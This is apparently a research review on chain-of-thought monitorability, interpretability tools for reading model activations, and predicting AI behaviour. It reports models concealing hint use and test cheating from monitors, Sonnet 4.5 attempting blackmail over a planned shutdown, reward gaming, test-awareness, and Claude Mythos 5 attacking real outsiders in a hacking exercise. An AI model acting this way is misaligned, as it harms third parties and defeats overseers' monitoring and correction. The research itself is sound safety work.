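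Experiments on open looped models give some support to both explanations. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave models questions and a user's correct guess at each answer, then had a monitor judge whether the reasoning showed that the model had relied on the guess. Their score accounts for questions the model would have got right without the guess. Suppose a model answers correctly 80% of the time with the guess and 40% without it. Then at least (80 − 40)/80, or half, of its correct answers with the guess depend on it. If the monitor detects reliance in 30% of those correct answers, the score is 0.3/0.5 = 60%.

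Wang and colleagues doubled the number of loops in a 1.4-billion-parameter version of ByteDance's Ouro from the usual four to eight, which increased the amount of silent computation without changing the weights. When the prompt told the model not to mention the guess, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Changes in accuracy or text length did not fully explain the drop. The score did not decline consistently on the other five tasks.

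Extra loops can therefore make a model harder to monitor, at least on some tasks and when the prompt asks for concealment. But looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. These models are all far smaller than Astra, and eight loops is twice Ouro's default, so we can't tell from these results what happened in Astra.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on November 10, uses two indirect measures of monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes. Models can do more without a chain of thought if their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a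 model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

The effect of reinforcement learning on a model's control over its reasoning apparently varies. In earlier work, OpenAI found that a small open model's control fell more than tenfold during this training, whereas Astra's rose. When it released Astra, OpenAI said it was quite confident that architecture had not caused this rise. The November analysis is consistent with that, because it connects architecture with a different ability, working without written reasoning. But most of Astra's decline in monitorability came from writing less, so a change of architecture could still have contributed to that decline.

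Other companies report similar trends. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, though it describes the reasoning as still legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, according to Davies and Bearman. A cause specific to Astra is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation. But Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies publishes all five indicators they consider necessary to track monitorability, so outsiders can't compare the models properly.

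### Training models to be easier to monitor

If shorter reasoning is the main problem, developers could let models write more, at a higher cost. Another option is to train them to put more information into the text they write. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning makes its output more predictable. The model answers the same question several times, and each attempt earns

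r = (1/L) × [log P(output | its own reasoning) − log(average P(output | reasoning from each attempt))],

where L is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose a model makes four attempts, and a one-token answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.275, and the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer has probability 0.8 whichever reasoning comes before it, the reward is 0, because the text adds nothing to what an observer could predict from the question.

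A model could earn this reward by giving ordinary phrases a private meaning. To discourage this, the training also penalises the model if the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs. The method doesn't use any particular monitor's verdicts, so the model doesn't learn what would get past that monitor.

The researchers first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly. On a set of difficult science questions, an AI judge's rating of how complete and readable the model's reasoning was fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56.3% of this loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

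They also tried the new training on a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests without revealing this in its reasoning. Before the new training, a monitor that read the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterward it caught 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model's cheating also fell from 86.3% of cases to 26.6%.

These results suggest that developers can recover some lost monitorability while keeping most of the efficiency gained from shorter reasoning. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness. The reward depends on how well the text predicts the output, so a false justification that reliably leads to the same answer could receive as much reward as a true account of how the model reached it.

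## Can unwritten deliberation be read from a model's activations?

Even when a model has been trained to write more informative reasoning, researchers have to read its activations to see the deliberation it leaves out. A probe can look for one fact chosen in advance, but an observer who wants to know what a model is considering usually doesn't have a list of possibilities to check. In 2026 Anthropic published two more open-ended tools, one that turns an activation into a ranked list of words and one that turns it into a short description in English. These tools can often reveal the option a model is pursuing and some of the steps that led to it, but they can't yet reliably show which options it rejected or why.

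### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

A small change to h, the activation for one token at a middle layer, spreads through the remaining layers and alters the top-layer activations for that token and every later one. If the change is small enough, doubling it roughly doubles the effect, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix can describe the effect. Each entry gives the change in one top-layer number per unit of change in one number in h.

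The matrix for a single text reflects both the model's general readiness to mention a concept and how the model is using that concept in that text. To isolate the general part, the researchers average the matrices over 1,000 texts, over the tokens where the change starts and the tokens it can affect. Suppose that pushing h in one direction raises the score of "hospital" by 3, 1 and 2 in three texts. The average effect is 2, so the lens associates that direction with "hospital". Another direction might raise the score by 3 in the first text but lower it by 1 and 2 in the others. Its average effect is 0, so the lens does not associate it with "hospital".

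The averaging produces one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation, the researchers calculate

softmax(W · norm(J · h)).

Multiplying h by J estimates what h contributes to the top layer, and norm rescales the result. W is the matrix the model uses to turn a top-layer activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and sorting them gives the ranked list. The logit lens, which was used to find Leela's forgotten puzzles, leaves out J, so it works less well in earlier layers, where the model represents concepts differently than in the top layer.

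Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lists make little sense in the first third of its layers and mostly show the next token in the last few. In the layers between, they often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, the list for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" includes "spider".

### Swapping a step or a plan

The lens also gives each word a direction in activation space, so researchers can test whether a word on the list affects the model's answer. They measure how strongly an activation points in each of two words' directions, then swap the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", Sonnet's answer changed from 8 to 6.

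They repeated this on 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step. After the swap, the answer that matched the new step ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers, so the model was using the intermediate step before it had worked out the answer. This counts against the objection that the swap might have changed the answer directly because the "spider" direction already contains some "8".

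The steps of longer calculations appear in order. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing any steps. The values 21, 42 and 49 rose up the lens's list together at first, but they reached the top in that order. Activation patching confirmed that each value mattered at about the depth where the lens had shown it.

The clearest example of a plan came from a rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Sonnet wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so Sonnet chose earlier words to suit the planned ending. This is backward planning, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's rabbit couplet, but one example can't show how often Sonnet does it.

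The researchers also gave Sonnet a choice between two strategies. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told Sonnet that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. Sonnet had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, then answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens mainly showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although both prompts mentioned both strategies. Swapping these words reversed the choice in both directions.

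The lens showed which strategy Sonnet had selected, and the swap showed that Sonnet used it. Neither showed Sonnet weighing the other strategy. Sonnet may not have compared them at all, since a simple rule, "repeat if happy, switch if sad", is enough to make this choice.

### What survives when the words are suppressed

Gurnee and colleagues tested which abilities depend on these representations by removing the ten strongest word directions at each token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for any word the model was likely to output next, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its ability to produce text.

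Sonnet remained fluent, and even the heaviest suppression barely affected its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, judge the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage. But its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, and it became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at completing analogies, translating and writing sonnets. It coped much better with school mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the text could hold the intermediate results.

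Some processing doesn't use these representations even when they are present. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced the representation of "Spanish" in its activations with "French". Sonnet then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

In another test, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the model's answer. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

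A model can therefore use information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass these representations in the same way, so they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring. A model that often made a certain kind of choice in training might likewise compare its options without any of them appearing in the list.

### A list of words without the connections

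About 25 word directions are typically active at any one token. Together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but they affect the model's answers more than this share suggests. In 90 questions with an unspoken step, swapping the part of the representation that the lens can read redirected 61% of answers, compared with 28% for swapping the much larger remainder. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the change from reaching the readable part.

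The lens can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token. It shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, as two separate words, and it may miss an idea that has no short name. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method for identifying concepts that take several tokens to express. The method generates candidate phrases, derives a direction for each from its text, and compares that direction with the activation.

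Longer phrases would still leave the connections between concepts unclear. If the lens listed "hospital", "bakery", "nine" and "one" for the delivery robot, an observer couldn't tell which number belonged to which stop. Some of the words might not be options at all. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words Sonnet had read were present at once. But after it had read only the word "shark" in a list of animals, the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". A related word such as "habit" in a rhyme might therefore be a candidate ending or just an association.

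Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reviewed the work at Anthropic's request and reproduced several of its results on an open Qwen model. Nanda accepts the evidence that models store intermediate variables in a form that many later computations can use, and finds the swaps and the ordered arithmetic steps especially convincing. But the lens reveals little about the algorithm that produces these variables. For example, if it showed "hospital" and then "west" for the robot, the network might have compared all four plans, or it might have learned that hospitals are usually worth the most. Nanda also expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce some false positives, and sees it mainly as a way to generate explanations that researchers must then test with other methods.

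### Turning an activation into a description

A sentence can express connections that a list of words can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to translate its activations into English and back:

1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a token's vector would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it.
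2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, 1 − E/E₀, where E is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and E₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. If E₀ is 1.0 and E is 0.3, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

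This score does not require readable English, and some early training runs produced garbled text even as their scores rose. The researchers therefore first train both copies on text summaries written by Claude, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

The researchers tried the method on Claude Opus 4.6, using the carrot couplet that had revealed Haiku's plan. The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a coming rhyme on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions. When they added the difference between these activations to Opus's own, Opus ended the second line with one of the new rhymes about half the time.

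So this description contained information that could change the rhyme. But when the researchers replaced Opus's activation with one rebuilt from the edited description, the model's behaviour didn't change. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they used the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. Each autoencoder reads only one layer, so it can miss a plan that has more influence at another layer.

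### Why a good rebuild doesn't guarantee a true description

A description can give the reconstructor enough information to identify the activation without being true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the school is closed" whenever the robot's network favours the hospital. The reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase into exactly the right activation, even though the phrase contains nothing true about the network's choice. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, noting that the score compares vectors and doesn't check whether the description is true.

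*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that, in artificial tests where the researchers knew the truth, verbalizers and reconstructors trained together developed private codes in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own autoencoders, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly. That makes a code based on exact wording unlikely, but a consistently false statement would also survive translation.

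A related system by Chalnev shows that a description can identify an activation without fully capturing what it contains. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Some claims in the Claude descriptions are false. One is that the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" appeared in the text before the couplet. Claims were right more often when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several tokens. On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

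Researchers can check a description's claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check its claims about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming them by other methods. Used this way, the descriptions can still help. In one test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive behind dozens of odd behaviours in a specially trained model, without seeing its training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them.

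The method also takes a lot of compute, since the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. The Jacobian lens is more practical for scanning long texts because it takes only one matrix multiplication per layer, plus the model's usual output step.

### Looking for the options a model rejected

Both tools have produced readings that seem to include an option the model rejected. In a simulated office, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before Sonnet wrote anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and later "leverage" and "threatening". Sonnet didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials, but it did in 13 of 180 after Gurnee and colleagues suppressed words that marked the situation as artificial.

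An observer might conclude that Sonnet considered blackmail and rejected it partly because it suspected a test. The suppression is evidence that this suspicion mattered in at least some trials, although Nanda notes that it also stops the model from writing about the test in its reasoning, which could itself change what the model does. It is less certain that Sonnet considered blackmail. "Leverage" is a natural word for the situation in the emails, so it might describe what Sonnet had read rather than an option it was weighing. In most trials with the suppression, Sonnet still refused and gave ethical reasons, and an observer could not have told from the list of words alone how much each reason mattered.

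In the other case, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The autoencoder's descriptions portrayed Opus as knowing about the reward and weighing odd and even answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited "reward" to "penalty" and steered Opus with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often.

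The edit tested only the apparent reason for choosing between what look like two options. Šekrst and Geld add that the activation might represent the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer, either of which would respond to the same steering. To test whether Opus was weighing both answers, researchers would have to change its assessment of one of them and see whether its preference shifted. The behaviour was also fragile and apparently didn't recur when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

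Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for a rejected option more directly. Gemma-4-31B read descriptions of small networks with two routes and had to choose the better route. Sion used a probe to test whether the model's activations just before it answered showed which point lay on the route it was about to reject.

Such tests can succeed for the wrong reason. If the only possible stops are the hospital and the bakery, a probe that detects "hospital" as the choice can identify the bakery by elimination, even if the network no longer represents it. Sion therefore built pairs of problems in which the model's choice and the candidates' own representations stayed the same, while the next point on the rejected route changed. The probe passed the control tests Sion had set to confirm that the method could work, but its accuracy on the rejected route was 52.1%, statistically indistinguishable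 from the 50% expected by guessing.

The result doesn't prove that Gemma ignored the other route. The model may have examined it earlier and discarded it, or stored it in a form this probe couldn't read. It might also have found the better route without tracing the worse one. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found information about correct routes that small models hadn't chosen, but its method measures averages over many problems, so it can't show what a model has just rejected on a single prompt.

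Reasons are harder to recover than options because a reason has to affect the choice. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether written reasons do. Six open models chose between candidates and often said they rejected one because its profile lacked a fact, such as a date of death. Adding the missing fact and asking again changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. If the irrelevant sentence changed 10% of choices, the missing fact would change about 28%. But Rastogi couldn't establish that adding the fact had a larger effect in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of an option the model hadn't mentioned. So the stated reason had some connection with the choice, but the models may have favoured any candidate that gained the fact.

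The same kind of test could check a reason read from activations. If the lens showed "closed" while the robot's network was rejecting the hospital, weakening that word in the activations should make the network more likely to choose the hospital without changing how it evaluates the other stops. Neither Anthropic study tests a full set of options this way. For now, an observer can use these tools to find a likely plan and confirm it by intervention, but the model may also have considered options that the tools don't show. Researchers could read two competing routes and the strength of each in the Sokoban network because they had already worked out which channels held them, and nobody has a comparable map of a large language model.

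## Can we predict what a system that searches will do?

Even when researchers can't read a system's deliberation, they can often predict from its goal whether it will succeed. The goal is much less useful for predicting which actions the system will take and what damage they will do. So far, the best way to predict those is to put the same system in similar situations many times and count how often each occurs.

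### Sure of the winner, unsure of the moves

If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. A weaker player therefore can't predict them all. But the stronger the program is, the more certain an observer can be that it will win. Being unsure of the moves but confident of the outcome is called Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write about characters far more intelligent than himself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, limits the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play.

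Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, imagines a weak player watching Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. The weak player can only guess the best move on the board, and would make the same guess for either player. Believing that Kasparov is stronger helps the weak player predict who will win, but not Kasparov's next move.

An observer's forecast of the moves can even be the same for a strong player and a very weak one. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the observer gives each a 5% chance. That forecast would fit a program that picks moves at random exactly, but the observer should expect the random program to lose. If the random program makes a move that looks bad, the move probably is bad, but if Deep Blue makes one, its search has probably found something the observer missed.

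A reader of the Arbital entry correctly objects that someone with enough time could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get every move right. The argument therefore applies only to people who predict the moves without doing the program's computation. Running a copy of a system is a legitimate way to predict what it will do. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so running a copy many times shows how often each action occurs but not which one will come next.

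### A known goal, competence and a closed domain

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that to predict Kasparov will win, you need to know that he is trying to. If he has decided to let a child win, his skill makes a loss more certain. We often have to guess the goal of a learned system. Someone who assumed that the Sokoban network was maximising its training reward would have predicted the wrong route in one of the tests described earlier.

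The system also has to be competent at turning its goal into actions. Leela can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move because later layers override the right one. Surprising moves don't show that a system is competent. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI could surprise people by searching among options they find hard to think about, even if it is less capable than they are overall. An observer could then predict neither its actions nor whether it would succeed.

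The size of the domain affects how well we can predict a system's moves. In tic-tac-toe, people who know the basic strategies can already play perfectly, so a more intelligent player has no better moves to find. Chess is too large for people to play perfectly, but its rules still determine which moves are legal and who has won. The real world has no fixed list of legal moves. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. In another Arbital example, people in the 11th century would understand cooling a house with river water but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. They could correctly predict that a much more capable builder would cool the house, but they could not foresee the electricity bill.

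Testers can also be wrong about whether a domain is closed. Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The evaluators could forecast whether Claude would solve the exercise, but that forecast didn't cover effects on computers outside the exercise.

### Two plans with almost the same score

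Suppose the delivery robot has two routes to the hospital. The one across a school playground scores 8.01, and the slightly longer one through a car park scores 8.00. If the robot's estimate for the playground route drops by 0.02, it takes the car park route instead, even though the score of its chosen route has changed by only 0.01.

More generally, if every estimate is within e of the plan's true score, the chosen plan's true score is at most 2e below the best available. In the worst case, the robot overrates the plan it chooses by e and underrates the best plan by e. With e = 0.05, an observer who knows the best available score can predict the chosen plan's true score to within 0.1. But the robot might choose any plan within 0.1 of the best, and there could be thousands. The guarantee also requires every error to be at most e, which is harder to ensure when a search covers many plans and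 favours the ones it overrates.

Now suppose the errors vary randomly from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each route. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, much larger than the true gap of 0.01. The robot crosses the playground in about 56% of runs and uses the car park in the other 44%. The observer can predict a result of about 8 with great confidence but can predict the route only slightly better than chance.

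That hardly matters if the routes differ only in length. But suppose children are using the playground and the score counts only deliveries and battery use. The robot then endangers children in 56% of runs. If engineers remove the errors from its estimates, it scores slightly better and endangers children in every run. If the playground route were the longer one, the same improvement would remove the danger. We therefore can't tell how much harm a system will do from how well it achieves its measured goal, unless we also know which high-scoring plans are harmful.

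The near-tie also means that the robot could avoid the harm with little loss of score, but someone has to think of adding a penalty for crossing the playground. A penalty of 0.02 would send an accurate robot through the car park and lower its original score by only 0.01.

Tests of real models also suggest that capability is a poor predictor of misconduct. In one evaluation, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no correlation across developers between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. The cheating included attacking systems that weren't the target. The institute attributes much of the variation to how developers trained each model.

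### Do most goals share the same subgoals?

Some actions may be predictable even if an observer doesn't know the goal, because they help with many goals. Suppose the robot's battery is low and it can reach only three of ten addresses without charging. If each address is equally likely to be its destination, the observer can predict with 70% confidence that a competent planner will charge first.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, applied this reasoning to advanced AI. Bostrom argued that a wide range of goals would give an AI reason to preserve itself, keep its goals unchanged, improve its abilities and acquire resources, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. If it is right, the most worrying behaviour of a powerful planner would also be among the easiest to predict.

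The 70% depends on how likely each destination is. If nearly all deliveries go to the three nearby addresses, the robot will seldom need to charge. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to study how rational agents would act if their basic desires were chosen at random. They would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, keep their desires unchanged or give them more choices later, as charging does for the robot. Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list and concludes that the results support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

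Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue something it wants. This is a reasonable point about rationality, but predicting what a system will do depends on how it scores its options. If the robot scores every plan by future hospital deliveries, a plan that lets someone reprogram it to deliver bread will score badly, and a search will reject that plan even if accepting it would be rational. If the robot only plans one trip at a time, being reprogrammed tomorrow won't affect the score of today's trip.

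Predictions also depend on how strongly a system pursues a shared subgoal. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with states, which often seek power without trying to destroy every rival, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. So the argument can justify predicting that a planner will keep its battery charged, but predicting that it will seize the power station requires further premises about its goals, its options and how far ahead it plans.

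### Steering a search by changing its objective

Some researchers think that explicit search would make AI easier to control, because people could inspect or replace the objective. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who long led AI research at Meta, calls his version objective-driven AI. The system uses a world model to search for the sequence of actions with the lowest total penalty. Some penalties depend on progress on the task, and others are fixed guardrails, such as a penalty for coming too close to people. The robot's penalty for crossing the playground would be a guardrail.

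For this to work, the world model has to predict that children will be in the playground, and the guardrail has to measure the danger correctly. Every action also has to come from the search, since a learned reflex would bypass the guardrail. Programmers could read the fixed costs, but the world model would still be a neural network, as hard to interpret as any other.

LeCun's proposal is for systems that engineers build around a search. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes doing something similar to a network that has learned to search on its own:

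1. Find the network's internal concept of what people want it to pursue, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the internal search process.
3. Change the search's target to that concept.

If this worked, it would correct a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective, like the agent that looked for red things instead of doors. It would not help people choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence. The method also assumes that the network contains a search that accepts different targets, and that its concepts match human ones well enough for researchers to find the right one. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that a network's concepts of the things people care about could be very fuzzy.

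A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that a network might consider only ten plans and choose the best, in which case most of the planning happens in generating the ten. If all of the robot's candidate routes cross the playground, giving it the goal of keeping children safe will only make it choose the least dangerous crossing. Another commenter gives the example of retargeting Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible. Its search could use the new goal, but its heuristics and endgame tables are specialised for winning. AlphaZero has the same problem, because its network learned which moves to examine from games played to win.

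Wentworth replies that many heuristics work for any goal in the same environment. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide wherever the exit is. People can also usually work out how to do unfamiliar tasks at work, which suggests that they have a search process that accepts new goals. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a network's skill is tied to one goal. If researchers could find where a particular network stores its goal, changing that goal, as in the test proposed earlier, would settle the question for that network.

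### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a system pursues the wrong goal competently, its errors should be consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the errors of language models are by asking the same question many times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9, but only the first is wrong in a predictable direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For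 multiple-choice questions, they used a version of this measure based on probabilities.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty alone could have explained this. But among answers to the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were also less consistent, although about equally accurate.

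The effect of model size depended on the task. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

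A larger share of error from variance doesn't mean that a model has become less predictable overall. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the variance share doubles from a third to two thirds, while the total error falls from 12 to 3. Averaging several answers can also reduce variance. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo one before making the next.

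Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. The robot example shows why this doesn't follow for side effects. If the ideal is never to endanger children and the robot endangers them in 56% of runs, bias² is 0.31 and variance is 0.25, so 44% of the error counts as inconsistent. Yet the robot pursues the same score in every run, and its route varies only because of small errors in its estimates.

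The tasks in the study also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched those tasks well. They expect bias to dominate where developers have specified the objective badly, because more capable models would pursue that objective more accurately. The models studied are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the results are better evidence about the effect of longer reasoning than about how today's models fail.

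### Do a model's explanations help predict it?

Another way to predict a model is to ask it why it made a choice. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. A model read a short profile, for example of a patient, and had to say whether the patient had heart disease and explain its answer. Other models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets and measured

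gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation that raises the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 80% removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to about 37%. Explanations by a different model that had given the same answer also helped, but by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points less, depending on the model family. So most of the benefit came from having a plausible explanation, and a small part apparently came from information the model had about itself.

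For each model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. The average gain was 6% on moral dilemmas, compared with 43% on diabetes diagnosis.

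Some of these failures could come from randomness in the model's answers instead of a bad explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of explanations should allow for this, because the same model can answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues checked for this randomness by running two models repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor could have achieved a gain of only 78%, but the explanations achieved 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

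A model's explanation is therefore useful evidence about how it will treat a similar case, at least when the model has no obvious reason to misreport. Mayne and colleagues caution that their measure is an average, which may not be enough where a single failure would be serious.

### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), which the institute published in October, tested whether the model's own judgement of the attack would have predicted what it did.

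Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either asked the model about the target and the limits of the task, or let it continue with simulated responses so that it could do no harm.

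After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed, but its behavior didn't change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

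Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the target was simulated, and the faulty arguments the researchers identified all supported that claim. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think it probably serves the goal of completing the task, though they have only indirect evidence for that. The behaviour resembles the robot's problem, since harm to an outsider doesn't affect whether the model solves the exercise. It doesn't show that Mythos 5 was searching internally, because a learned habit of persisting could produce the same behaviour.

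Replaying the situation predicted the behavior better than asking about it did. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

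The models' reasons for stopping may help predict what they would do under other conditions. Opus 5 mostly stopped because it considered the attack harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier.

Replays are informative only if the model behaves in them as it would in a real situation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it got were fabricated. Mythos 5 wrote about the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but newer Claude models, which attacked far less, did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or only better at recognising a test.

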